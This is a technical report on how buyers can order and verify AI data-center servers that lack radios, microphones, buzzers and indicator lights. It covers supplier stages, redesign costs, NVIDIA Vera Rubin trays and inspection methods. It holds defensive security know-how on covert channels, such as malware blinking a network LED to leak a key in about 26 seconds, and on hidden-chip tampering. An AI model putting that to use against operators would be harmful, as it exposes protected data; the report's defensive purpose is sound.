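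Dell sets the XE9780's fan speed from the temperature of the incoming air and the list of installed parts, and also adjusts it to the temperatures of the parts themselves. Without the part temperatures, a server might still run, but its fans would always have to spin fast enough for the heaviest possible load. It also could not detect that a loose cooler was making one chip overheat.

Oxide uses a separate controller to run the fans partly because the chips could overheat badly before a crashed operating system recovers. Electrical faults leave even less time, so the controller has to respond immediately when a voltage goes out of range. Otherwise, the hardware could be damaged while software elsewhere is still diagnosing the problem.

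Power readings also help staff find faults that would otherwise slow down a whole cluster. At IBM, a training job on 768 GPUs suddenly became almost three times slower. One of the job's 96 servers had a faulty power card and had cut its GPUs from 400 to about 150 watts to protect them and the remaining power supply. Every other server had to wait for it. IBM now finds such servers by checking a counter in the GPUs.

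Cooling problems rarely interrupt training. Of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified, two came from the cooling system and one from a GPU's thermal contact or sensor. These numbers are probably low because temperature control works well, so they are a poor argument for removing the sensors.

### Limiting who can read the sensors

An operator who cannot remove the sensors can still limit which software reads them. Oxide wires the separate temperature sensors, the fan controls and the fan-speed signals only to the small controller, so any other software has to get readings from that controller. Malware on the main processors therefore cannot read the fan speeds directly, which makes it harder for it to receive heat signals like those in BitWhisper.

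The memory modules are harder because the main processor needs data from them to start, and their temperature sensors share the same wires. Oxide prefers to put the controller between the processor and the modules. The controller would read the modules and pass on the startup data, but it would not have to pass on the temperatures, which the processor does not need. Oxide planned to test this in a prototype.

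This arrangement does not hide everything, because the main processors can probably still read the temperature sensors built into them.

Oxide chose the design mainly for reliability and simplicity, but its engineers also note that detailed power measurements have occasionally revealed protected data inside a processor. The controller is unlikely to record power more than once a second, which is too slow for most such attacks. However, the power circuits can measure much faster, so an attacker who took over the controller might get more detailed readings. Concentrating the sensors in one controller makes its software more important to protect, and the software in ordinary BMCs has had serious flaws.

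Fault records also need protection. Oxide's engineers warn that an attacker who knows which part has failed could send a malicious replacement or pose as the technician sent to fix it. Anyone in the aisle can get the same information from an amber fault light, which is a small further reason to cover or remove it.

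## Can hyperscale and Open Compute suppliers build such servers?

Suppliers can build AI servers without radios, speakers or microphones, and mostly already do. Indicator lights are harder to remove. A large buyer can probably get its suppliers to leave them off boards made to its own design, but network cards, drives and power supplies come with their own lights, and NVIDIA's newest rack-scale system lets buyers change only a few modules. The engineering costs little compared with the servers, so the size and timing of the order matter more than the cost.

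### From reference design to rack

A server usually starts as a chip vendor's reference design, a complete example of how to power, cool and connect the chip. An original design manufacturer (ODM) turns that design into a product. ODMs design and build servers for cloud operators or for other brands. Their engineers choose the remaining parts, lay out the circuit boards, write the bill of materials, and build and test prototypes.

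The industry numbers the steps in manufacturing a server. At level 6, machines place parts on the circuit boards and solder them. At level 10, workers fit the boards, drives and cooling into a case or tray and test the finished machine. At level 11, they install the machines in a rack and connect them. One company may do all the steps, or a different company may do each one.

The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, often order servers from an ODM to their own specification. A company that wants a few hundred servers usually picks a model from a catalog and can choose only its options. The table shows how a buyer could remove a part at each stage.

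| Stage | How to leave the part out | Work the maker has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Reference design | The chip vendor offers a version without it | Most of the design and testing that follows |
| Board design | The ODM draws a board with no place for it | Prototypes, electrical tests, interference and safety tests |
| Board assembly (level 6) | The ODM deletes it from the bill of materials | A check that the board and its firmware work without it |
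| Server assembly (level 10) | Workers leave out the module or fit a blank panel | A check that the server starts and reports no fault |
| Rack integration (level 11) | The buyer chooses other power shelves, switches or doors | A test of the complete rack |

The cheapest way to change a board is to delete a line from its bill of materials. The placement machine then skips that part and leaves its pads empty. But the rest of the circuit still has to work without it, and the firmware may report the missing part as a fault. Trouble is unlikely with a missing buzzer but possible with a missing temperature sensor.

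Manufacturers already leave parts off boards to save money. Oxide's *RFD 88* describes two expensive chips in AMD's reference designs that engineers use to vary a memory voltage while testing a new board. Operators normally don't need the chips, so Oxide's engineers expect that most manufacturers leave them off production boards. This is easy to do because AMD's reference designs also include a simple fixed circuit that supplies the correct voltage when the chips are absent.

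Manufacturers also have to show that a server is electrically safe and does not cause too much radio interference. Leaving off a light or buzzer rarely affects either, but a new board layout can change the server's radio emissions, so the manufacturer normally has to measure them again. Leaving out a radio should reduce the paperwork, because the United States and many other countries require separate approval for transmitters.

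NVIDIA also has its own review. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware Infrastructure*, Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and others sell systems that are based on its reference architectures and have passed a Design Review Board. NVIDIA is unlikely to object to a missing buzzer, but a manufacturer that redesigned a board might have to repeat the review.

### Buyers who already leave things out

The Open Compute Project (OCP) grew out of servers with unnecessary parts removed. Facebook published the first designs in 2011, for its data center in Oregon. The servers had no paint, logos or decorative front panels. Facebook left these out to save money and energy, but a buyer concerned about security can use the same method, specifying what it needs and having an ODM build only that.

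Hyperscalers still do this with much larger parts than a light. The standard design of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems includes a BlueField-4 module, which connects a server to the wider data center network. The module has its own processor, 128 gigabytes of memory, a 512-gigabyte drive and a BMC. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, expect most hyperscalers to replace it with their own module or a cheaper network card. They think only CoreWeave and some smaller cloud companies, which have less capacity to customize, will keep it.

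A company that is already designing a replacement module can leave out the lights at almost no extra cost, because it has to draw and test a new board anyway. The cheapest time to ask for a server without certain parts is therefore when the supplier is about to redesign the board for another reason.

Smaller buyers can decline optional parts. Dell, for example, sells its Quick Sync 2 wireless module separately. This takes no engineering, but it works only for parts that the manufacturer has made optional.

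Oxide went further and designed its own boards. Its engineers chose which controller each signal goes to and planned to use the same type of controller in the server, the network switch and the power shelf. A company with that much control can apply one policy on lights and sensors to a whole rack without negotiating with three suppliers.

Even Oxide had to work within limits that AMD set. It could not change how AMD's processors read data from the memory modules at startup. AMD's firmware also requires the voltage-testing chips to be a particular type in a particular place, although AMD's documentation describes them as "user selected". Oxide's servers have no large accelerators, so its experience is only partly relevant to AI servers, where the accelerator maker controls more of the design.

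### A separate board for the BMC

The BMC used to be part of the main circuit board, so changing it, or the lights and ports next to it, required a different main board. OCP's specification for a datacenter-ready secure control module (DC-SCM) moves the BMC and some security chips to a small separate board. According to Electronic Design, the companies adopting the specification include Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

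The internet company Cloudflare (2023) worked with Lenovo to design such a module for its own servers and published the result through OCP. Cloudflare is much smaller than Google or Microsoft, so a buyer does not have to be among the largest to get a custom module. Buyers who want a standard module can choose from several suppliers. Flex (2025) sells two models, one for each of two recent versions of the specification.

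A small board is cheaper to redesign than a main board full of fast connections to processors and memory. The buyer also pays for the redesign only once, because it can use the same small board in several types of server that have the right connector.

The modules that manufacturers sell today have lights. Lenovo's *LEDs and buttons on Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM)* shows five on the front of one module, for power, location, system health, and the link and activity of the management network port. Another module has seven, according to Lenovo's *System I/O board LEDs*, including two "heartbeat" lights, one for the BMC and one for another chip on the module.

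*Project Argus* (Open Compute Project, 2023), a design that Cloudflare and Lenovo contributed, has sections on external buttons and lights and on intrusion detection. A buyer who asks for a module without lights should make sure it still has intrusion detection.

The first Lenovo module also has two USB ports and a video connector. The USB ports may be a bigger security problem than the lights, so a buyer who pays for a custom module should probably have them removed too, if technicians can manage with just the network port.

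### The lights that OCP requires

Open hardware designs can still require indicator lights. The Open Compute Project's *OCP NIC 3.0 Design Specification* (2019) covers a type of network card that many AI servers use, including Dell's XE9780. It requires a link light and an activity light for every port. The link light is green at full speed and amber at a lower speed, and the activity light is green. A manufacturer can leave out the amber color if the network chip has too few connections, but the card still needs the green lights.

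The rule depends partly on space. If the card's metal bracket has room, the lights must be there. If connectors fill the bracket, the manufacturer may put the lights on the underside of the card or send their signals to the server, which can display them on its own board. Lights on the server's board are optional, so a crowded card in a server that does not display the signals seems to follow the rules without any lights. But OCP also writes that every port needs its two lights "for all" uses of the card, so a buyer should not rely on that reading.

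The OCP specification recommends that the activity light blink between once every two seconds and five times a second, however much data is passing through. That is too slow for the light to reveal the data by accident. But if malware could switch the light on and off at the highest recommended speed, making ten changes a second, it could send a 256-bit key in about 26 seconds. Malware might also be able to exceed the recommended speed, depending on how the card controls the light.

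Software can already make these lights blink on purpose. OCP allows manufacturers to use the link light to identify a port. To do this on NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 card, a command makes one of the two lights blink yellow once a second. Four blinks a second indicate an error.

OCP's rules are meant to make lights easier to see. The network card specification sets their colors and brightness. In *Indicator Specification Proposal*, a 2018 presentation for Facebook, Haken called for lights visible from 40 degrees to either side, including to color-blind staff. A light that a technician can see from an angle is also easier for a security camera to record. But Haken also wanted every light to give technicians information they can act on, so a buyer could argue for removing any light that duplicates what the BMC reports.

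By that test, the network lights are not essential. OCP notes that software can always read a port's actual speed through the management interface. The card's connection to the server does not depend on the lights, so a card without them should work normally. It would not fully comply with the specification, however, and the manufacturer would have to stock a second version of the card. The 2019 text is version 1.00, and OCP has since accepted version 1.6, so an order should refer to the version that the supplier uses.

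### What no-radio products cost

Cisco has sold "no radio" versions of office equipment to secure sites for years. These products show that a large manufacturer can offer the same product with and without a part, under separate part numbers, although they are not servers. The prices below come from Cisco's online store for remanufactured equipment, which also lists each product's price when new.

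| Product | Standard, new | No radio, new | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8832 conference phone | $2,520.55 | $2,520.55 | None |
| Codec Pro video system | $31,544.70 | $31,644.80 | $100.10 (0.3%) |
| Desk Pro video screen | $16,303.70 | $17,442.70 | $1,139.00 (7%) |

The phone is the best comparison because Cisco charges the same for the standard and no-radio versions and states that the no-radio version has no built-in Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The two versions of the Codec Pro have slightly different names in Cisco's list, so they may differ in other ways.

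The Desk Pro is more troubling because Cisco sells it as "No radio" but lists built-in Wi-Fi on the same page. Somebody probably copied the text from the page for the standard model, for which Cisco also lists Bluetooth. A buyer can't tell from the page alone whether the device has a radio, and should get written confirmation that it doesn't. The two models' part numbers are also easy to confuse, since they differ only by the letters "NR".

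The "No radio" Desk Pro leaves out only the radios. It still has a camera and four microphones, which it needs for video calls. A buyer who wants several kinds of parts removed has to name each one.

These prices are a poor guide to what a server maker would charge. A manufacturer bases its price on what customers will pay as well as what the change costs. Customers who need a no-radio product for a secure room have few alternatives, so Cisco could probably charge more than it does.

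### NVIDIA's finished trays

The strongest evidence that buyers will have less choice concerns NVIDIA's plans. In late 2025, Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* reported an unofficial account from J.P. Morgan that NVIDIA would supply the Vera Rubin generation as fully assembled trays, with processors, memory, network cards and cooling already installed. Tom's Hardware estimated that such a tray makes up about 90% of a server's cost. NVIDIA's partners would add the rack, the power supplies and their own BMC.

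Chu and colleagues at the research company SemiAnalysis later gave a more detailed account that largely agrees. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 18 computing trays with four GPUs each. The trays have no internal cables. Instead, each tray's modules plug into a central board called the midplane. NVIDIA says this design cuts assembly from two hours to five minutes.

| Module | Number per tray | Contents | Can the buyer use its own? |
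|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 2 | Two GPUs and a processor | No |
| Orchid | 4 | Two network chips, two network ports and a drive slot | No |
| Midplane | 1 | Connections between the other modules | No |
| Power delivery | 1 | Voltage conversion for the front modules | Yes |
| BlueField-4 | 1 | Network processor, memory, drive and BMC | Yes |
| System management | 1 | Security chips and DC-SCM | Yes |

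A buyer's own module must match the size and connectors of the one it replaces. In the previous generation, the GB300, hyperscalers could also change the drives and much of the networking, and the front halves of their trays differed greatly.

The three modules that buyers can replace contain the BMC and probably most of the lights that show the health of the tray. A buyer who replaces only the management module will still have a BMC in the tray, because BlueField-4 has its own.

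The network lights are harder to remove because they are probably on the Orchid modules, and only NVIDIA could approve a module without them. NVIDIA would then have to make, test and stock a second version for customers who want it. A tray has up to eight ports for connections to other racks. If each port has two lights, as on the ConnectX-8 card, a rack has up to 288 network lights. The drives may have lights as well.

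Liquid also cools everything in the new tray, so it has no fans whose noise malware could use to send data. Since the trays need no airflow, a solid door on the front of the rack could hide all their lights, including those that NVIDIA will not remove. The network cables would have to pass through or around the door, and the operator would need to check that the switches and power shelves stay cool.

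NVIDIA plans to contribute the tray design as an open standard and has more than 50 partners making systems and components for it. A published design would help a buyer find out which parts a tray contains, but it would not require NVIDIA or its partners to make a version without some of them.

NVIDIA also sells Rubin GPUs in groups of eight, which server makers build into machines of their own design, as Dell did with the XE9780 for an earlier generation of GPUs. More of the design can be changed in such servers, but Chu and colleagues report that each GPU gets half the network bandwidth of one in the NVL72. Each GPU can also exchange data at the highest speed with only seven others, instead of 71. Few buyers training large models would accept these limits just to remove indicator lights.

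AMD leaves somewhat more to the companies that assemble its Helios racks. These companies buy and install part of the memory. Companies that design their own accelerators, such as Google and Amazon, have the most freedom, because they decide what is on the boards. They can require the same of every supplier, at least for the systems they use themselves.

### What a redesign costs per node

Suppose that a redesign costs $2 million, including engineers, prototypes and tests. This figure is an assumption, and a simple change to the bill of materials would cost much less. The cost per node is

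c = F / N

where F is the one-time cost and N is the number of nodes. An order of 20,000 nodes pays $100 each, and an order of 500 pays $4,000 each.

Chu and colleagues estimate a hyperscaler's capital cost for the Vera Rubin NVL72 at $3.28 per GPU per hour over four years. That comes to about $115,000 per GPU, or $460,000 for a four-GPU tray. The estimate probably includes a share of the network and other equipment, so the tray itself should cost less. The table treats each tray as one node.

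| Nodes ordered | Approximate value of the order | Redesign cost per node | Share of a $460,000 node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $230 million | $4,000 | 0.9% |
| 2,000 | $920 million | $1,000 | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | $9.2 billion | $100 | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | $46 billion | $20 | 0.004% |

If a node costs half as much, the shares double, but the redesign still adds less than 2% to the cost of even the smallest order, so it is affordable in every row. A supplier might still charge more than its costs. If it added 7%, as Cisco does for the Desk Pro, a $460,000 node would cost $32,000 more, which is eight times the redesign cost per node in an order of 500.

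Delay could cost more than the redesign. At $3.28 per GPU per hour, 20,000 trays with 80,000 GPUs represent about $262,000 of capital cost every hour. If the finished trays had to wait for an extra test, the buyer would lose $2 million, the whole redesign budget, in less than eight hours and about $44 million in a week. With 500 trays, losing $2 million would take almost 13 days.

A large buyer should therefore care much more about the schedule than about the engineering bill. If the supplier designs and tests the new version while it is still preparing the product for production, the change may cause no delay. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that draws on 21 experts, says that security features in general are simpler and cheaper to build in at the start than to add later.

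It may already be too late to change the Orchid modules in the first Vera Rubin systems. In 2026, NVIDIA announced that the platform was in full production, with hundreds of companies in its supply chain. A buyer who wants different modules would do better to ask about the next generation.

### Why small orders are difficult

Small buyers can afford the redesign but may not find a supplier willing to do it. Chu and colleagues describe Rubin as a $500 billion build-out. An order of 500 trays would be less than 0.05% of that, while 20,000 would be nearly 2%. A supplier can sell everything it makes without building a special version for a small customer.

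The number of suppliers is also falling. Chu and colleagues count only three companies that can assemble the new trays automatically: Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. Smaller manufacturers can buy trays from one of the three or assemble them by hand, which the simpler design has made easier. Hand assembly may suit a small custom order better, because a technician can fit a different module without interrupting an automated line.

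Several small buyers could also order together. Four companies that each wanted 500 nodes could cut the cost from $4,000 to $1,000 per node by agreeing on one design and one list of parts. A government that wants secure AI servers for its own use could join them, or it could publish a specification for servers that suppliers would offer to everyone.

A special version's part number can also reveal to people in the supply chain which servers are going to a buyer with valuable secrets. An attacker who wants to plant a device would find it easier to target 500 marked boxes than to guess among 100,000 identical ones. IAPS lists tampering before installation among the threats to AI data centers, and regards parts made in China as especially risky. A buyer can reduce this risk by inspecting servers at the factory and on delivery, or by choosing a version that many other customers also order.

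### Spare parts, warranties and other suppliers

Spare parts can be harder to get than the original equipment. The reseller Creation Networks' *Cisco Room Bar Pro CS-BARPRO-NR-K9=* warns that no-radio equipment is harder to find at short notice than standard stock, and recommends keeping a spare. The reseller has an interest in selling spares, but the warning is plausible because distributors have little reason to stock versions that few customers order.

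The same problem would be worse for servers. If 1% of nodes need a hands-on repair each month, 500 nodes need about 240 repairs in four years. If a tenth of those involve the custom module, the buyer needs about 24 spares. The buyer should order them with the servers, because the supplier may not want to restart production for so few boards. A buyer with 20,000 nodes would need about 960 spares, enough for a supplier to consider a later order.

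When a server is down, staff may also be tempted to install a standard module. A connector that fits only the custom version would prevent this but add to the cost of the redesign. Keeping standard modules out of the building is a cheaper solution.

A buyer is less likely to have trouble with the warranty if the manufacturer leaves a part out than if the buyer removes it. A manufacturer that sells a version without a buzzer has little ground to refuse a repair because the buzzer is missing, but it might refuse if the buyer cut the buzzer off. The contract should also require that warranty replacements match the original order, since manufacturers often send replacements from a common pool. Many suppliers expect to get failed parts back, but a high-security site may not let a part with memory leave the building.

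Suppliers of sub-assemblies are probably the hardest to persuade. Each Vera Rubin rack has four power shelves with six power supplies each, and the companies that make them sell similar units to many other customers, as do the makers of drives, switches and cooling equipment. IAPS warns that attacks are easier to neglect when responsibility for the defense is divided among several vendors. For example, the server maker can deliver exactly what the buyer ordered and still leave dozens of lights in the rack on parts made by other companies.

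It makes sense for most buyers to have each supplier remove the parts it alone controls, such as a buzzer, a wireless module or the lights on the BMC module, and to cover the remaining parts. Buyers can cover them with a solid rack door without any supplier's consent.

### RAND's purpose-built inference centers

Most of the methods above remove features from a commercial server. RAND's August 2026 design for SL5 data centers that only run finished models would instead start with the few things the site has to do and include only the hardware features those require. RAND calls this "concept-to-circuit" because the security requirements guide every decision from the overall plan down to the electronics.

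RAND would divide each center into strictly separated parts and connect some of them with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of the most important components meet their specifications.

The approach suits the removal of parts well, because an engineer working on a minimal design has to justify including a light, whereas in an ordinary order the buyer has to justify removing it. Simple hardware also makes proofs easier, because every additional feature has to be analyzed.

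Fixed software would also help. If the operator rarely installs anything new, malware has fewer ways to get in and the hardware can stay the same for longer, so a custom board is less likely to become obsolete soon after purchase.

Such a center could be fairly small. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a tray of four has about 1,150 gigabytes, just enough for a model with a trillion one-byte parameters and a little working data. An order of 500 trays would fill 28 racks and could run hundreds of copies of the model. Spread over that order, a $2 million redesign would cost $4,000 per node, the highest per-node cost in the cost table.

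That price should not deter the national security agencies, emergency services and pilot projects RAND has in mind. If one of them paid an extra 5% on a $230 million order, it would have $11.5 million for engineering. This could pay for new management and power modules, and perhaps for a special version of the network modules if NVIDIA agreed. It would be far too little to develop a new accelerator, so even a purpose-built center would probably have to use commercial GPUs and accept many of their maker's design choices.

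RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so an operator who wants such a center this year can't order one from a catalog. A prototype of a few racks would be a good way to find out which parts suppliers will leave out and how much they charge for it, before anyone commits to thousands of nodes.

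## How can one server be shown to lack these parts?

The most reliable way to show that a server lacks a speaker, light or radio is to open it and compare its boards with a drawing of what should be there. Software can't do this alone, because many of these parts have no identifier that software can read. It is much harder to show that nobody has hidden an extra part in the server, and no inspection can prove it completely.

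| Method | Declared radio | Declared light, buzzer or simple microphone | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's own inventory | Found if it is switched on | Not found | Found only if it identifies itself |
| Maker's signed component list | Found if it is switched on | Not found | Found only if it identifies itself |
| Visual inspection | Found, unless it is inside another chip | Found, if somebody looks at every board | Often found, unless something covers it |
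| X-ray imaging | Found, unless it is inside another chip | Usually found | Sometimes found |
| Electrical measurement | Probably found | Depends on the wiring | Often found, if it draws power from the board |
| Listening for radio signals | Found if it transmits during the test | Not found | Found if it transmits by radio during the test |

None of these methods is good at finding a radio built into a chip that has another main purpose, so somebody still has to read the data sheets.

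### What the server's own inventory can find

A server builds its inventory by reading identification data from the devices connected to it. A network card returns numbers that identify its maker and model, and a memory module has a small chip that stores its description. The BMC collects much of this information, and the operator can read it over the network.

A Wi-Fi module would normally appear in the inventory because it connects like a network card or a USB device. But a module disabled in the firmware settings may not appear, so a missing entry could mean that the radio is switched off rather than removed. An operator should enable every device in those settings before reading the inventory.

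A light has no digital identity. It has two electrical contacts and glows when current flows between them, and the BMC can usually switch on the current without detecting whether a light is there. Most buzzers work the same way. A simple microphone connects to a chip that processes the sound. That chip may report its own identity, but it usually can't detect whether a microphone is attached. A USB microphone does have a digital identity, so the inventory would include it.

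The inventory can also be wrong about lights, because a BMC may get its list of them from a file written for the server model. That list can include a light that the maker left off and omit one that somebody added. Malware that controls the BMC could also falsify the inventory.

### Signed component lists

Dell offers a signed inventory called Secured Component Verification, which is meant to reveal whether somebody changed a server between the factory and the customer. In 2021 Dell hired a security company to review it. NCC Group's *Secured Component Verification* (2021) describes the process:

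1. After building the server, Dell runs a program on it that collects identifying details of its components.
2. Dell adds a cryptographic signature, so that nobody can change the list unnoticed, and stores it in the BMC.
3. When the server arrives, the customer starts it from a trusted copy of an operating system and collects the details again.
4. The customer's program compares the two lists and reports any differences.

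According to Dell Technologies, the list includes components' unique identification numbers, so it can reveal that somebody replaced a part with another of the same model. NIST's *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022) describes a government demonstration of how to check delivered computers that included the tool among its products.

However, the signed list misses the same parts as the ordinary inventory, because much of its information also comes from the BMC. If the factory fits a buzzer by mistake, neither list includes it, so the two still match.

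Most components also report their identity without cryptographic proof. At the time of the review, only the BMC and a separate security chip could provide it. The technology exists for other parts too. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) lists processors, GPUs and network chips among the devices that can do this. Such proof makes it harder to pass off a fake GPU as a real one, but it doesn't help with a part that has no identity.

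The signature is also weak evidence against hidden parts. NCC Group's review covered attacks during transport but not a compromised factory or component supplier. A part hidden before Dell made the list would not show up as a difference.

For lights and buzzers, a signed photograph of each finished board and a list of the places the maker left empty would be more useful. This might cost little, because factories already take high-resolution pictures of boards for quality control (Weiss, 2025, *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging*). The buyer would still have to trust the maker, but the maker has little reason to lie about lights or buzzers.

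### Looking at the boards

An inspector who has the bill of materials and a drawing of the board can check each place that should be empty, where the bare metal pads are easy to see. A buzzer is often a small cylinder with a hole in the top, and a Wi-Fi module usually has a connector for an antenna. Microphones are harder to spot because they can be only a few millimeters long, like the one in the NanoKVM.

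The main difficulty is getting a clear view. Heat sinks and cooling plates cover much of the board in an AI server, other parts are on the underside, and the power supplies are closed units from another company. A thorough inspection requires taking the server apart and, if it is liquid-cooled, draining the coolant.

Looking at the outside of a closed server is faster but proves less. The inspector can tell the BMC to turn on every light, then check which ones glow. If a light stays dark, the maker may have removed it, but it may also be broken, or the BMC may not have carried out the command.

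Cameras could make inspection faster, but software is bad at noticing that a part is missing from an unfamiliar board. In *PCB-MC*, Villa, Gibson and Talavera (2026) marked 9,435 places where a part was missing in an existing collection of 615 images covering 197 board designs. They trained several programs on some of the designs and tested them on others. The best program failed to detect 75% of the missing parts, and its scores imply that roughly nine in ten of its reports were wrong.

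A standard object detector failed to find 87% of the missing parts, including all the missing lights. The result for lights is less certain because the collection has only 19 of them. The detector did better on missing chips, presumably because they leave larger marks on the board, but it still overlooked 68% of them.

Villa and colleagues gave the programs a harder task than a buyer would, because a program that has never seen a board has to work out from bare pads and printed outlines that a part belongs there. A buyer knows the model and can compare each board with a picture of an already inspected one. *RefDiffNet* (2026) describes earlier systems that use such reference pictures to find missing, misplaced or incorrect parts.

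Weiss reports much better results with this approach. The software learns what is normal for a design from 20 to 100 reference boards, then checks each new board in less than a second. Weiss gives an accuracy above 99.3%, with fewer than 1% of anomalies missed and a false-alarm rate below 0.5%. In production, the software found missing and added parts, an extra wire, and a chip soldered on top of another.

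These figures need independent confirmation. Weiss works for Cybord, a company that sells this kind of inspection, and does not say how many altered boards the test included or whether the false-alarm rate is per board or per part. If it is 0.5% per part, a board with 2,000 parts would produce about ten false alarms. Still, the contrast with Villa and colleagues' results suggests that good reference pictures matter more than the choice of software.

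### X-ray imaging

X-rays can show what is under a chip or between the layers of a circuit board. Comparing the X-ray of a suspect part with that of a genuine one is an established way to find counterfeits. MIRI notes that the SL5 draft standard also calls for X-ray examination.

An X-ray shows a part's shape and density but not what it does, so a radio on the same piece of silicon as a processor would look like the rest of the chip. Fine details are also hard to see in a modern accelerator. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) describes three-dimensional scans of a Tesla P100, an older NVIDIA GPU, and warns that stacked layers and materials of similar density can obscure the features an inspector is looking for.

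The sharper of the two P100 scans had a resolution of 0.7 micrometers. If each point is that wide, one cubic centimeter contains about three trillion points. Scanning a whole server that finely is impractical, so inspectors have to choose which chips to examine. A coarser scan is enough to find a buzzer but may miss a bare chip.

Kabin, Schaeffner and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth Attacks on PCBs*, hid chips inside a circuit board and under another chip's package, then took ordinary and X-ray pictures. They concluded that this kind of tampering is feasible and extremely hard to detect if the attacker is thorough. Their devices did not work, so the experiment does not show what such a part could do once installed.

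A laboratory can go further and cut the parts open. MIRI expects this would discourage many attackers, but is unsure whether inspectors or attackers would have the advantage in the end. Cutting up a server also destroys it, so the result is useful only if the other servers match it.

### Electrical measurement

Any part that draws power from a circuit board slightly changes how the board's power circuits respond to electrical signals. An inspector can send weak signals at many frequencies into these circuits, record the response, and compare it with a trusted board's response. The server is off during the test, so detecting a radio doesn't depend on it transmitting.

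In *PDNPulse*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) tested this on several kinds of boards. They built ten copies of the Arduino Due, a small hobbyist computer, and added unauthorized chips to five of them. One of the additions was a tiny chip for leaking data through an indicator light. They detected all five altered boards with no false alarms.

But five out of five is weak evidence. A method that detects only 55% of altered boards would still find all five about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A larger test is needed before anyone relies on the 100% figure.

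AI servers are also much more complicated. The Arduino Due has more than 50 parts, and the largest board that Zhu and colleagues tested, a PC motherboard, has hundreds. In their simulation, adding capacitors to the power circuits made an extra chip harder to detect, and a server board has many capacitors. Measuring at several points helps. On the Arduino boards, accuracy was between 62% and 91% with one point and 100% with four.

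The method can miss a part that has its own battery or draws power from a data line. It may also miss an ordinary light powered by a chip's control pin. It also does not identify what has changed. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that external electrical tests are generally worse than imaging at locating an added circuit. *There's Waldo* (2025) describes software that detects tampering with 96.7% accuracy and shows which frequencies led to the result, as a first step toward identifying the altered part.

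A related method uses two antennas to measure how radio waves travel inside a closed case. Any change in the case's contents alters the measurement. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) reports detecting a needle 0.1 millimeters thick under ideal conditions. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, pushed a slightly thicker needle into a desktop computer at 250 positions. They detected it at every position with a very wide range of frequencies, but missed it at 77.2% of them with a narrow range.

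This could protect a server after an inspector has checked it, but it can't show that the server lacked these parts to begin with. It also requires putting a radio in every server, which defeats the purpose of leaving radios out.

| Experiment | Method | Number tested | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villa and colleagues | Camera, unfamiliar boards | 615 images of 197 designs | 25% of missing parts | Roughly nine in ten reports |
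| Weiss | Camera, 20 to 100 reference boards | Not given | Over 99% | Under 0.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Arduino Due | Electrical | 5 genuine, 5 altered | 100% | 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, PC motherboard | Electrical | 4 with one transistor, 3 with another | 100% | 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, network card | Electrical | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | 100% | 0% |
| Shaygan Tabar and colleagues | Radio waves in the case | 1 computer, 250 needle positions | 100% (wide range) or 23% (narrow range) | 0%, because they set the threshold that way |

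None of these experiments used an AI server.

### Listening for radio signals

An inspector can test for a working radio by putting the server in a shielded chamber, which keeps out signals from phones and broadcasters, and recording what the server emits. Manufacturers already use similar chambers for interference tests. The server's memory and power circuits also emit radio waves, so the inspector has to look for signals that another server of the same model does not produce.

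A radio that is off emits almost nothing, and some, like the Quick Sync 2 module in Dell's R760xa, stay off until someone presses a button. A hidden transmitter might send one short burst a day, and a radio that only receives might never transmit. An hour of silence in the chamber therefore shows only that the server did not transmit detectably during that hour.

The inspector can improve the test by enabling every wireless setting, pressing every button and restarting the server several times. This should expose most declared radios, because their makers designed them to turn on when a user enables them. It works less well on a hidden radio, which may stay off until it receives a signal that only the attacker knows.

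MIRI proposes leaving sensors in place to detect signals that should not be there. Sensors that run for years are far more likely to pick up an occasional burst than a test of a few hours. But they would detect a radio only after it had started sending, and it might already have sent a short secret such as a key.

### Making a reference unit

Most of these methods need a reference unit, a fully inspected server against which the inspector compares others of the same model. A buyer could make one as follows:

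1. Choose several servers at random from the first delivery, so that the supplier can't prepare a special one.
2. Get the bill of materials and a drawing for every board, including boards from other suppliers.
3. Take the servers apart, photograph both sides of every board, and check each place that should be empty.
4. Read the markings on the chips and look up whether any of them has a built-in radio or microphone.
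5. X-ray the areas that remain out of sight, and record the electrical and radio measurements.
6. Lock one server away and store the records where nobody can change them.

The buyer needs several servers because even genuine boards differ slightly. If the records came from only one, the inspector could not tell normal variation from tampering.

A more basic limitation is that a reference unit can only show that other servers match it. If someone hid an identical chip in every server at the factory, every server would still match. *Parasitic Circus* (Saadat Safa, Schaumont and Tajik, 2024) points out that a trustworthy reference board requires a trustworthy factory, which a buyer may not have.

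Researchers tried replacing the physical reference with a computer simulation based on the board's design files. They tested one board with 242 parts and added up to nine capacitors across two of its power circuits. The simulation usually matched the right version of the board, but a board with seven added capacitors matched the simulation with five more closely than the one with seven. The method also needs detailed design files and the approximate electrical properties of each part, which few buyers of AI servers have.

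### When the maker substitutes an equivalent part

Manufacturers often replace a part with an equivalent one, for example because the original has sold out. A careful inspection will flag the new part even though nothing is wrong. Weiss's software flagged a crystal oscillator, which keeps time for a chip, because it came from a different company and looked slightly different, although it did the same job electrically.

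Electrical measurements have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues bought seven new PC motherboards of the same model from two production lines, and could tell the lines apart by a single transistor. Both versions were genuine, but the researchers treated one as counterfeit for the experiment. The detection rate for these boards was 100%, so the method would also flag every harmless substitution of this kind.

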